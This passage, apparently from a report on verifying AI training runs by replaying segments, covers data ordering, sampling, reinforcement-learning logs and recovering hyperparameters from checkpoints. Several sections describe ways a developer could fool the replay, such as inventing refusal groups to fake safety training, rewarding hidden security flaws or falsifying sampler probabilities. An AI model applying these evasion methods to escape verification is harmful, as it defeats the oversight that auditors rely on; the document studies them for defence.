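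How much the order of batches matters depends on the learning rate. If the rate is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the two orders in the example end at 0.0399 and 0.0397. On the relative error measure of Choi and colleagues, swapping the batches gives an error of 0.33 at the higher rate and 0.005 at the lower one, so the swap at the lower rate would pass a replay with a threshold of 0.05. Real models are far more complicated, but a developer that misreported the order of batches within a segment might well pass a replay that allows some tolerance, though it would almost certainly fail one that requires an exact match.

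Developers choose the order of the data over a whole run, and training on the same documents in reverse order would produce a different model. The smaller version of Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights, trained first on 5.93 trillion tokens of broad data, then on 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic data, and finally on a mix that included long documents.

### What one segment shows of the mixture

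At 1,000 tokens per document, the 2 billion tokens in a segment make up 2 million documents. This is only 0.01 percent of the corpus, but the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction it covers. If a source supplies a share p of the documents and the inspector counts that source among n documents, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a source makes up 5 percent of the data and the segment contains 2 million documents, the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.015 percentage points. An inspector who can tell the sources apart could therefore place the true share between 4.97 and 5.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. One segment would be nearly as useful as the whole corpus to someone who wants to copy the proportions.

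The formula assumes that every document is an independent draw from the same mixture. Open-1B nearly meets this assumption for its four sources because the loader picks each document's source at random. But a source's share of documents can differ from its share of tokens. The long scientific and mathematical texts account for 8 percent of Open-1B's tokens but only 1.6 percent of its documents.

The assumption that documents are drawn independently is weaker within a source, because the loader finishes one shard before starting the next. If a shard holds similar pages, a segment will contain large clumps of similar text. If the loader drew 100 documents at a time from the same source, 2 million documents would amount to only 20,000 independent draws, and the standard error would rise tenfold, to 0.15 points.

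Open-1B's loss curve suggests that its training data was clumped in some way. The training loss, averaged over 2,000 steps, was 2.56 after 150 billion tokens, 2.66 after 250 billion and 2.56 again after 300 billion, while the loss on a fixed set of other text fell steadily. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the unevenness to variation in the data. Each average covers about 7 million documents, so a swing that large would be very unlikely if the documents had been drawn independently. Differences between shards are one likely cause. An inspector who re-executes a segment of such a run could learn the source proportions accurately and still be misled about the topics within a source.

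A curriculum, in which the mixture changes during the run, causes larger errors. Suppose a source is absent from the first nine tenths of the run and makes up half of the last tenth. Its overall share is 5 percent, but any segment would show either none of it or about 50 percent. The tiny standard error would be valid only for that segment.

### Detection against exposure

Drawing more segments reduces this problem and makes cheating riskier. If 5 percent of the segments are false, 59 random draws have a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). Together the 59 segments contain 118 billion tokens, or 0.59 percent of the training data.

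Someone who wanted the corpus itself would gain little from 0.59 percent of it. The draws reveal more about the mixture, because they sample it across the whole run. If the mixture never changes, 118 million documents give a standard error of 0.002 percentage points for the share of a source that makes up 5 percent of the data. With the curriculum described above, the error is about 2 points, because the estimate depends mainly on how many of the 59 draws fall in the last tenth of the run. The same draws would still reveal that the mixture changed and roughly when, which a competitor might value more than the average mixture.

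Drawing several segments can also show which documents the developer valued most. Olmo 3's developers discarded low-quality pages and included the best ones up to seven times. Suppose that 5 percent of the documents in the example run are copies of pages that appear seven times each, at random points. Only about 30 of these pages would appear twice in a single segment, but about 100,000 would appear more than once across 59 segments. An inspector could find these repeats without the text, since identical documents have identical hashes.

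Open-1B has no trade-off between coverage and confidentiality, because nothing in it is secret. Its developers want many independent auditors to replay individual steps until they have covered the entire run. Replaying every step of a confidential run would expose the whole run to the replay environment.

### Early data and late data

How much a segment exposes also depends on which data it draws from. About 76 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's main mix come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and about 80 percent of Open-1B's data are public web text. A segment drawn from such a mix mostly contains text that a competitor could also collect, so it mainly reveals which pages the developer kept.

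The later 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3 are more distinctive. They come from 24 sources, and about 58 percent of them are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote the text. One source, CraneMath, consists of mathematical web pages rewritten by another model. In a short test run, it raised the score on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, by 18.5 points. Its 5.6 billion tokens would fit into three segments of the example run. A reader may not need even that much synthetic text, because a few hundred examples could be enough to recognise the method and imitate it.

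If the example run had a selected phase of the same relative size, that phase would contain about 330 billion tokens, or 165 segments. An inspector who drew one of those segments would see 0.6 percent of the phase, but only 0.01 percent of the whole corpus.

The inspector has reason to look closely at this phase, because a small amount of data there can change the model considerably. Yet 59 random draws from the whole run would miss the phase entirely about 38 percent of the time. If 5 percent of the phase is false, the inspector would need about 50 draws from the phase alone to be 95 percent sure of drawing a false segment. Those draws would expose almost a third of the developer's most carefully chosen data, whereas the 59 draws from the whole run would expose only 0.59 percent of the run's data.

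### A verifiably random order

A correct replay does not show that the declared data is the only data that could have produced the resulting weights. A developer that knows the current weights can construct documents whose gradients push them in a chosen direction, for example towards a model that it actually trained on other data. Researchers have also steered training by carefully reordering existing data.

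Choi and colleagues propose to prevent this by taking the choice of order away from the developer. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together, adds a short number r, and hashes the result to get the seed of the run:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The developer joins the training documents and a 32-bit number end to end, then applies a public hash function to the result to get a seed. The developer may choose the number freely, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns the seed into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the documents. The documents at the end of that order become the validation text.

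To target particular weights with a document, a developer has to know when the run will use the document and what the weights will be by then. Under this scheme, changing a single character of the document changes s, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. The edited document then appears at a random point in a different run, so the developer can only proceed by trial and error. In the example run, getting ten documents into ten chosen segments would take about 10⁴⁰ attempts, each starting from new weights.

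Open-1B's order does not have this property. It is reproducible, but its seed, 42, does not depend on the text of the documents. A dishonest developer using the same loader could train up to some step, write a document to suit the weights at that point, and put it in the right place in the corpus without disturbing the rest of the order. Committing to all the data before training would also prevent this, as Shavit suggests. In the protocol of Su and colleagues, the dataset is fixed because the model's owner publishes it and a different party does the training. A frontier developer is usually both owner and trainer. With the hashed seed, the inspector does not need proof of when the developer settled on its data.

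To check the seed, the inspector needs only the documents' hashes. For the 20 billion documents of the example run, these total 640 GB at 32 bytes each. Plain hashes would let the inspector test whether any text it already has, such as a newspaper article, is in the corpus, because exact copies have the same hash. At least for such text, this would disclose much more than 59 segments do. A hash tree, which Choi and colleagues suggest, would limit what the developer has to reveal. The full list could also stay inside the trusted cluster.

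In a replayed segment, the cluster can compare the batches directly with the order the seed prescribes. For the other segments, the memorization test gives statistical evidence, but it can only identify which segment a text belongs to, not its position within that segment. The method therefore requires at least two checkpoints for each pass through the data. It also does not protect against undeclared extra data. A developer could mix batches from a secret second dataset into the declared order, and the seed would still be correct.

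Curricula limit the method further. The generator can shuffle documents within each part of a declared curriculum, but if the developer sorts them strictly from easy to hard, the seed no longer affects the order. When data arrive in stages, Choi and colleagues compute a new seed for each stage, which works only if each stage has too many documents for the developer to try every order. A computer can quickly search the 3.6 million possible orders of ten documents, but no computer could search all the orders of the selected phase's 330 million documents. Even then, the developer can choose the selected data after seeing the weights from the main phase, so it knows the new phase's starting weights, though the seed prevents it from knowing the later ones. The more often a developer chooses new data based on the current model, the less protection the random order gives.

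Reinforcement learning has no finished dataset to hash before training begins. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to it, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend advance commitment to it.

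## Reinforcement-learning segments

In reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training text. The training code gives the model a task, the model attempts it several times, and a program called a grader scores each attempt (called a rollout). The update then makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system for programming tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer 2 in virtual machines that each hold a codebase. The model can edit files, run commands and search the web, and it continues from whatever these tools return. If a rollout gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from it, so one rollout can consist of several linked texts. The final score applies to every token the model produced in them.

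The training batches depend on the current weights, on random draws, and on what the tools and graders return. In an update-only replay, the inspector accepts the developer's log of all this and repeats only the weight update. In a full replay, the cluster also regenerates the rollouts and rescores them.

### How much training takes this form

At the end of 2024, reinforcement learning could be a small part of a run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, about 0.2 percent, for all post-training. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported 20 times more reinforcement learning than for the previous version, on the same pre-trained model. Post-training took more computing than pre-training the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor puts "additional training and RL" at 85 percent of the computing, without separating the two.

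Cursor specialises in programming and has built on open models, so its shares may be higher than those of a developer that trains a general model from scratch. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small models to find the best share of a fixed budget to spend on reinforcement learning. That share rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. The example model is about 1,500 times larger than the second of these, so these figures support only a rough guess that the share at the frontier is between a fifth and a half. The share of chip time is probably higher still, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak rate, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pre-training.

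Suppose the example model gets 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning after pre-training, with 1,000 tasks per step, eight rollouts per task and 25,000 tokens per rollout. Each step then has 200 million tokens, ten times as many as a pre-training step, so a ten-step segment contains the same 2 billion tokens as before. This phase, including both generation and updates, takes about 12 percent of the run's total computing, a modest share by the figures above.

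### Repeating only the update

Many developers score each rollout relative to others on the same task. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method of this kind, the training code subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, A. In simplified form, each token that the model generated then contributes this to the update:

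min(p ÷ q, 2) × A × ∇ log p

Here p is the probability that the training software gives the token, and q is the probability that the sampler, the software that generates the rollouts, gave the token when drawing it. The last factor is the direction in which the weights would move to make the token more likely. The ratio p ÷ q corrects for differences between the two programs. The cap of 2 stops a few rare tokens from dominating and comes from the version tested in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026).

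The formula contains no reward, grader or environment, so an update-only replay needs none of them:

| Item | Update-only replay | Full replay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Needed | Needed |
| Rollout tokens, with those from the model marked | From the log | Generated again |
| Sampler's probabilities | From the log | Computed again |
| Advantages | From the log | Computed from new scores |
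| Sampling software, settings and seeds | Not needed | Needed |
| Older versions of the weights | Not needed if the log has the probabilities | Needed |
| Environments and tools | Not needed | Needed |
| Graders | Not needed | Needed |

Suppose four rollouts on one task receive the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If another grader gives the same rollouts 10, 2, 2 and 10, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, which gives the same advantages and therefore the same update.

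Because the replay uses logged advantages, the developer can keep the grader out of the cluster, but the replay cannot verify the grader. A developer might declare that it rewarded code for passing tests when it actually rewarded code with a hidden security flaw. If the logged advantages are the ones the training used, the replay will reach the recorded weights whichever the developer rewarded.

How much an inspector can learn about the rewards from the advantages depends on the formula. Cursor subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would magnify trivial differences in groups where every rollout is correct. Without the division, the first grader's advantages are ±0.5 and the second's are ±4, so the inspector can recover the scale of the rewards and is missing only their zero point.

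The log should record token numbers rather than text, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence, as Li and colleagues point out. If the sampler excludes unlikely tokens before drawing, the logged probability must be calculated over the remaining tokens. The token numbers and probabilities for one segment take up only 16 GB at 4 bytes each.

Other records can be much larger. In a mixture-of-experts model, the sampler and the training software may send the same token to different experts. Cursor therefore records the sampler's choices for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer and makes the training software use them, except for choices that are implausible according to the training software's own router. If the example model had 60 such layers and used eight experts per token in each, these records would add about 1.9 TB per segment at 2 bytes per choice.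 One correction method that Li and colleagues tested also needs the sampler's probabilities for its 128 most likely tokens at every position, which would add about 2 TB.

Developers already have practical reasons to keep part of this log. To avoid repeating long programming rollouts after a failure, Cursor saves finished groups with their advantages and the version of the weights that produced them. It also saves snapshots of the environment's memory, so a restarted job can give the grader the restored codebase.

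### Repeating the rollouts as well

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the computing for group-relative training into generating rollouts, updating the weights and evaluating rewards. An update-only replay repeats only the weight updates. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. A full replay of a segment would therefore take a third more arithmetic than an update-only replay, plus the work of running the graders and environments. The difference in chip time would be larger. If generation used the chips a quarter as efficiently as the update, a full replay would take about 2.3 times as long.

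The environments may be harder to supply than the chips. Cursor runs hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster, along with a separate copy of its product's servers for tools such as code search. The offline cluster cannot repeat a web search, and the results might have changed since the original run. The developer could supply the recorded result, but it would be useless if the model searched for something else during the re-execution.

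A re-executed rollout can easily differ from the original, because a single different token changes everything after it. If rounding changed one token in 10,000 on average, only about 8 percent of the 25,000-token rollouts would match the originals. Baker and colleagues judge that hardware randomness can be controlled with little overhead when a model only generates text, so the developer may be able to repeat the rollouts exactly if it prepares for this.

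A less resource-intensive check falls between the two replays. The cluster can feed the logged tokens through the sampling software and compare the resulting probabilities with the logged ones, without sampling new tokens. It can also run the logged tool calls from saved snapshots and rescore the logged result. Because the text comes from the log, it always fits the recorded tool responses. This check shows that the model could plausibly have produced the rollout, but the developer may still have picked it from many others.

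### Older weights and mismatched probabilities

Chips would sit idle if every update had to wait for the slowest rollout, so large systems generate rollouts and update weights at the same time. In this asynchronous training, the rollouts in a batch come from older weights. Cursor also loads new weights into the sampler mid-rollout, so the first and last tokens of one rollout may come from different versions of the weights.

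For a full replay, the log has to record which version of the weights generated each token. The replay produces the versions within the segment, but the first rollouts may have begun before the starting checkpoint. If the sampler can be four steps behind, the cluster needs four earlier versions, which would take 8 TB as full 16-bit copies of a model with a trillion weights. Cursor found that the difference between successive versions of its model, which also has about a trillion weights, compresses to "a handful of gigabytes". Four such differences might take 20 GB.

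Even with identical weights, the sampler and the training software often assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in kernels, order of addition and numerical precision. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference was small but could reach 1.0 for extreme tokens, which means one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

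Li and colleagues separate the two causes by computing a third probability, using the training software with the sampler's older weights. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, and the training software gives it 0.48 with the same weights and 0.60 with the current ones. The overall ratio of 1.2 is the product of 0.96 from the difference in software and 1.25 from the newer weights.

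One experiment measured the effects of a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for 40 steps on number puzzles. Distances are given in units of the usual distance between two models trained separately without a mismatch. With a sampler that used 8-bit arithmetic and no correction, the trained model ended 12.7 units from one trained without a mismatch and solved 26.4 percent of the test puzzles, compared with 46.5 percent without a mismatch. With a sampler that kept its initial weights throughout, the distance was 345 units and the model solved 0.2 percent, fewer than before training. Multiplying by the capped ratio p ÷ q cut that distance to 4.5 units, and the model solved 20.9 percent. These were short runs on one kind of puzzle, but they suggest that an honest developer could fail a replay that used the wrong correction or probabilities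 from different sampling software.

A dishonest developer could also exploit the correction by entering a false q. If p and q are both 0.5, the ratio is 1, but entering q as 0.25 during training would make the ratio 2 and give the token twice its proper influence. An update-only replay would reproduce this error. Recomputing q could expose it, but honest differences can be very large for single tokens, so the inspector would need to look for a pattern across many tokens.

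### Tasks, graders and safety training

A reinforcement-learning segment can expose a larger share of the developer's material than a pre-training segment does. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice. If the example run follows that rule, it uses 10 million tasks, and one segment contains 10,000 of them, or 0.1 percent. Fifty-nine draws would bring 5.9 percent of the tasks into the cluster, compared with 0.59 percent of the pre-training data. Cursor also favours harder tasks later in training and judges difficulty partly by how many turns the rollouts take. Draws from different stages would reveal that policy.

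An update-only log does not show what the developer discarded. The developer could generate 16 rollouts for a task and keep the eight that best served a hidden aim. Li and colleagues note that even ordinary filtering by reward makes which rollouts enter a batch depend on their outcomes. An inspector can test the selection with a full replay if the developer has declared the selection rule and supplies the discarded rollouts or the means to regenerate them.

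Some graders are much easier for a cluster to run than others. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. A short program can check both. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the grader first uses a second language model to convert each travel plan into a structured form, so the cluster would need that model as well. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as unfinished to-do lists. It sometimes adds more during the run, as it did after the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. A full replay would need the version of the grader used at each step.

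Someone who could read an update-only log might reconstruct much of the grader without ever seeing it. Each group of eight rollouts allows 28 comparisons, or 280,000 in a segment, and developers train reward models on comparisons of this kind. Specific rules could show up as well. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort from the reward:

penalty = ((1 + kx)¹⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ (k(1 − h))

The effort x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and h set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and h = 0.5, an effort of 3 subtracts 2 points and an effort of 8 subtracts 4. If two otherwise equal rollouts had these efforts, their undivided advantages would differ by exactly 2, and an inspector could trace the curve from enough such pairs.

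Safety training is especially easy to misrepresent in an update-only replay. If all eight rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. This can happen when the model solves an easy arithmetic task eight times or refuses a request for help with weapons eight times. A developer that claims to have trained the model to refuse these requests could therefore replace such arithmetic groups in the log with invented groups of refusals, and the replay would still reach the recorded weights. A penalty on drift in the model's probabilities, which Cursor uses, would make this harder because it gives even the tokens in these groups some effect.

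When the advantages are not zero, an update-only replay shows whether the update encouraged or discouraged refusals. A full replay can also show that the model produced those refusals and that the declared grader rewarded them. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a developer's code could secretly switch to a safer model for safety-related queries, so the inspector would have to check the sampling code too. Shavit would test the finished model's safety separately, by running agreed benchmarks on the final weights inside the cluster.

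Shavit mentions rules that depend on the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning. To check compliance with them, the inspector needs to know the type of each update but not what the grader rewarded.

### Committing to data that do not exist yet

Shavit's proposal to commit to training data in advance cannot cover rollouts, because the rollouts for step 5,000 do not exist until the model has nearly reached that step. Baker and colleagues rule out a verifiably random data order for reinforcement learning for the same reason.

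The developer can still commit early to the tasks, environments, graders and selection rules, but it would have to declare any later changes, such as Cursor's additional rewards. For what it can't commit to early, Shavit's scheme already has the developer periodically submit hashes of its records and keep track of all randomness. He singles out reinforcement learning with learned reward models as hard to repeat and calls for better replication tools.

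Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the data was generated. The developer could supply the program that generated it, and the inspector could rerun the model on randomly chosen prompts. They caution that a program can also generate malicious data, so the program itself may need an audit.

They also suggest that the developer produce values in a fixed order or within set times, or make them depend on a number from the inspector. In a reinforcement-learning run, the developer could send the inspector a hash of each batch of rollouts before using it, and the inspector could reply with a random number that sets the seeds for the next rollouts. The developer could then not generate those rollouts in advance, or try many seeds and keep the most useful result. In asynchronous training, the number would affect only rollouts that had not yet started.

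Baker and colleagues present these constraints as possibilities and do not claim to know which combination would suffice. Random seeds would not stop a developer from choosing the next tasks after seeing the current weights, so the developer would also have to commit to the order of the tasks or to a fixed rule for choosing them. The developer could still design an environment whose tool responses steer the model towards particular rollouts, so the inspector would need to examine the environments even if every seed was correct.

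## Architecture and hyperparameter schedules

The replay machine needs the training program to turn a checkpoint and a batch into an update. The program contains the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate). Shavit counts hyperparameters, along with weights and data, as proprietary information that a verification system should not leak. The architecture and hyperparameters are hard to hide from anyone who can read the checkpoints, because the shapes of the stored weights reveal much of the architecture and the changes in the weights reveal many of the hyperparameters.

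### What names and shapes give away

A checkpoint stores the weights as tensors, which are blocks of numbers such as matrices. In safetensors, a common file format, a header at the start of the file lists each tensor's name, number format and shape. *Metadata Parsing*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, explains how to read this header over the internet without downloading the weights. One entry for GPT-2 is named "h.10.ln_1.weight" and has the shape [768]. The tensor belongs to a normalization step in layer 10, and 768 is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model.

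MiniMax-M2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is a useful example because both its weights and its settings are public. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 229.9 billion weights. The shapes below follow from the published settings, and someone who had only the header could reason in the other direction:

| What the header lists | Shape or number | What follows |
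|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 200,064 × 3,072 | Vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, width of 3,072 |
| Layer numbers in the names | 62 | Depth of 62 layers |
| Router in each layer | 256 × 3,072 | 256 experts per layer |
| Matrices of each expert | Three with sides of 1,536 and 3,072 | Inner width of 1,536 |
| Query projection | 6,144 × 3,072 | 6,144 query values per token |
| Key projection | 1,024 × 3,072 | One sixth as many key values |

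With a separate output table, these shapes account for about 228.7 billion weights, within 1 percent of the published total. Replacing the real names with random ones would not hide much, because the same group of shapes would still occur 62 times and only the vocabulary tables have a dimension of 200,064.

### What the shapes leave open

MiniMax-M2 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts. The 8 is recorded in a separate configuration file on Hugging Face and doesn't appear in any of the shapes above. If each token went to k experts, the model would use about 2.8 + 0.88k billion weights per token, excluding the vocabulary tables. With k = 8 this gives 9.8 billion, which matches the published number, but the same weights could also be run with k = 4, using 6.3 billion per token, or k = 16, using 16.8 billion.

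An inspector could try to estimate k from the running time of the replay, but adding or removing one expert changes the active weights by only 9 percent. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chip utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and implementation. The running time therefore gives only a rough estimate of k unless the inspector knows how efficiently the program runs.

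Testing the model would not show how many experts the run used per token either. FriendliAI's *Why top-k = 4 is reasonable* describes a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that uses four experts per token instead of six, with unchanged weights. Both versions solved 158 of 164 tasks on HumanEval, a programming test. A replay with four experts would still fail, because the gradients would differ. In this model, however, the number does appear in the shape of a tensor. The first three layers choose experts from a fixed table with six columns and one row for each of the 129,280 tokens in the vocabulary.

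The shapes of the weight matrices also don't show how attention is divided into heads. In attention, a token compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their contents. Each head does this separately with its own share of the numbers in the queries, keys and contents. Suppose the query is (1, 1), the keys of two earlier tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their contents are (4, 0) and (0, 4). A single head weights both tokens equally and returns (2, 2). If two heads handle one number each, each gives its better match a weight of 0.73, and the result is about (2.9, 2.9), even though the model's parameters are the same.

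MiniMax-M2's 6,144 query values could form 48 heads of 128 values, 96 of 64 or 24 of 256. The configuration on Hugging Face lists 48 heads. The length of the model's query normalization vector doesn't show which split is right, because vLLM's *minimax m2*, code for running the model, normalizes the whole projection at once, so the vector has 6,144 entries. If the model instead normalized each head separately with a shared set of scale factors, the vector would be as long as one head, and the number of heads could be calculated from it.

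Other choices add no tensors. MiniMax-M2 encodes a token's position by rotating 64 of the 128 values in each head, and the tensor shapes don't indicate that number. Two configuration files for this model family have the same width, depth and heads but different maximum text lengths, 196,608 and 204,800 tokens. NVIDIA's configuration code for DeepSeek-V4 includes the formula that scores the experts and a limit of 10 on certain intermediate values. The program also includes the attention mask.

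An inspector can infer part of the loss function from tensor names. MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-V4 both have extra modules that predict tokens further ahead, so their tensor names suggest that the loss has an extra term, but do not show its weight.

### Values in the segment and the rules behind them

For most settings, the replay machine needs the value that applied during the segment and has no use for the rule that produced it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports both for its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

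| Setting | Needed for a segment in the main phase | Rule for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | Linear rise over 2,000 steps, then constant, then a cosine-shaped fall to 0.00002 |
| Batch size | 94.4 million tokens | Rise from a smaller size, then constant |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | Constant |
| Text length | The current length | 4K tokens at first, then 16K, 64K and 1M |
| Weight of the extra loss term | 0.3 | Fall to 0.1 when the learning rate starts to fall |

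The machine also needs the clipping threshold, which limits the length of the whole gradient. If the threshold is 1 and a batch produces a gradient of length 4, the code multiplies every entry by 0.25. For a segment of 100 steps, a developer could supply the 100 learning rates and the few other numbers without revealing the formula for the schedule.

The architecture can also change on a schedule during training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens. It switched to sparse attention, which considers only selected parts of the earlier text, when the sequence length reached 64K tokens. An inspector can re-execute a segment from before the switch without sparse attention.

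Some rules respond to events. When the loss suddenly jumped, DeepSeek's training code returned to a slightly earlier point in training, then chose experts with an older copy of the weights for a while. Replaying a segment from such a period requires the expert choices or the older weights, but not the test used to detect jumps.

### Recovering hidden values from consecutive states

Suppose the developer gives the local values to the machine and hides them from someone who can read the state of the run before and after a single step. With AdamW this does not work. The formula for the change Δ in a weight θ is:

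Δ = −η(u + λθ)

This is the last line of AdamW's calculation rearranged, with η for the learning rate, λ for the weight decay and u for the normalized update, m̂ ÷ (√v̂ + ε). The reader can see θ and Δ, and can calculate u from the averages saved after the step. Only η and λ remain unknown, and large groups of weights share them, so two weights are enough:

| Weight before the step | Normalized update | Observed change |
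|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.000255 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.000156 |

Putting these numbers into the formula gives two equations:

0.000255 = η(0.8 + 0.5λ)

0.000156 = η(0.5 + 0.2λ)

Multiplying the upper equation by 2 and the lower one by 5 leaves one ηλ in each. Subtracting cancels them and gives 0.00027 = 0.9η, so the learning rate is 0.0003. With that value, either equation gives a weight decay of 0.1.

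Rounding hardly affects the estimate of the learning rate if the states include the 32-bit master weights. Near 0.5, the rounding error is about one ten-thousandth of the change in the example, and the reader can average over billions of weights. In the 16-bit format of MiniMax-M2, neighbouring values near 0.5 are at least 0.002 apart, so most weights of that size would not change in a single step. The reader might still recover the learning rate by averaging over many weights, but less precisely.

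The reader can find the decay rates β₁ and β₂ in a similar way, using only a few weights. Each weight gives two equations, one for each of its running averages, and adds only one unknown, its gradient. With β₁, the reader can calculate the gradient for the whole model. If that gradient's length is exactly 1 at several different steps, the clipping threshold is almost certainly 1. If no step needed clipping, the reader learns only that the threshold is above the longest gradient.

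Muon makes the calculation slightly harder, because the training code usually multiplies its updates by a fixed scale factor. DeepSeek-V4 rescales each update matrix so that its entries have a typical size of 0.18. An inspector who did not know this number could find only its product with the learning rate from those matrices. But the model's embedding table uses AdamW, and DeepSeek chose the scale so that Muon could reuse AdamW's learning rate. The inspector could therefore find the learning rate from the embedding table and divide the product by it to get 0.18.

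### States many steps apart

In the example run, the saved checkpoints are 100 steps apart. The change in a weight between checkpoints is the sum of 100 updates, while the saved averages mostly reflect the last 10 or 20. Each additional weight adds one equation and about a hundred unknowns, so the two-weight method no longer works.

The reader can still bound the learning rate. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the normalized update cannot exceed about 1.2 in either direction, so if a weight close to zero moves by 0.012 over 100 steps, the average learning rate must have been at least 0.012 ÷ (100 × 1.2) = 0.0001.

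An inspector may learn more from rare tokens. If a token has not occurred for a long time, its row of the embedding table receives no gradient, and only weight decay changes the numbers in it. This requires that the embedding table be separate from the output table and that the developer apply weight decay to it. If one of these numbers shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4985 over 100 steps, the learning rate times the weight decay is about 0.00003 per step, but the inspector cannot work out either setting alone from this.

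Someone who also has the batches and the program can replay the segment with several guesses and keep the one that ends closest to the recorded weights. Each guess takes about seven chip-days in the example run, and a rival developer has enough compute for that. Widely spaced checkpoints therefore protect the settings mainly from people who lack the data or the program. The replay machine also passes through all 100 intermediate states, so two consecutive states leaked from its memory would again be enough for the two-weight calculation.

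### What several segments add

Many learning-rate schedules are simple enough to reconstruct from a few values. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) uses a short warm-up, a long constant phase and a linear decay to 10 percent of the peak over roughly the last tenth of training.

Suppose the example run follows this pattern with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. The rate is 0.0003 in most segments, 0.000246 in one at step 920,000, and 0.000138 in one at step 960,000. It fell by 0.000108 in those 40,000 steps. Extending the line backwards gives 0.0003 at step 900,000, and extending it forwards gives 0.00003 at step 1,000,000. An inspector can therefore infer the start, slope and end of the final phase from two segments.

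This calculation assumes that the learning rate falls linearly. A cosine-shaped fall between the same end points has the same value halfway through, so the inspector cannot tell the two apart from a segment in the middle of the phase, but can from segments nearer its ends. If the inspector sees the learning rate at each step, a single segment from the final phase shows the slope.

Short phases are easier to miss. A warm-up of 2,000 steps covers 20 of the 10,000 segments, and 59 random draws have about an 11 percent chance of including at least one. Segments from the constant phase don't show when the learning rate will begin to fall, and the developer may not have decided yet. The same mixture-of-experts study saved checkpoints during the constant phase and lowered the learning rate from each one to imitate training runs of different lengths.

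An inspector could re-execute every segment of a run and still not see the experiments that led to its schedule. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) publishes the kind of record that a commercial developer would keep private. Its researchers trained a 130-million-parameter model with a base configuration for the Muon optimizer, then changed one setting at a time. The base run ended with a loss of 3.464. Changing the setting for the learning rate's decay phase from 0.8 to 0.2 raised the loss to 3.516, while changing it to 1.0 raised it only to 3.467. An inspector who replayed the base run would see the 0.8 but could not tell that 1.0 was almost as good and 0.2 much worse.

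Developers also run scaling studies, in which they train small models of several sizes to predict which settings will suit a large one. A rival who learns that the example run used a learning rate of 0.0003 can copy it for a similar model, but without the scaling study, the rival would have to guess the right value for a model ten times as large.

An inspector also doesn't learn from a replay why the developers chose a design or which alternatives they abandoned. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion weights and 64 attention heads. Its developers chose 64 to make the model more efficient to run, based partly on another laboratory's findings. MiniMax tried a mixture of attention types in an earlier model before returning to full attention for MiniMax-M2.

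### Restricting the structure of the program

A replay can match the record perfectly even though the program does something other than training. Baker and colleagues give the example of code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the data file. As a defence, they propose that the inspector accept only programs with this structure:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ))

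W stands for the weights, X for the batch and L for the loss. The forward pass f runs the batch through the model, and the backward pass calculates the gradient g. The update rule u may use current and past gradients but not the batch itself. Its output is the full amount added to the weights, with the learning rate already included.

The developer supplies these parts as separate functions. The inspector runs the code that connects them to each other and to the data files, and isolates each function from everything else:

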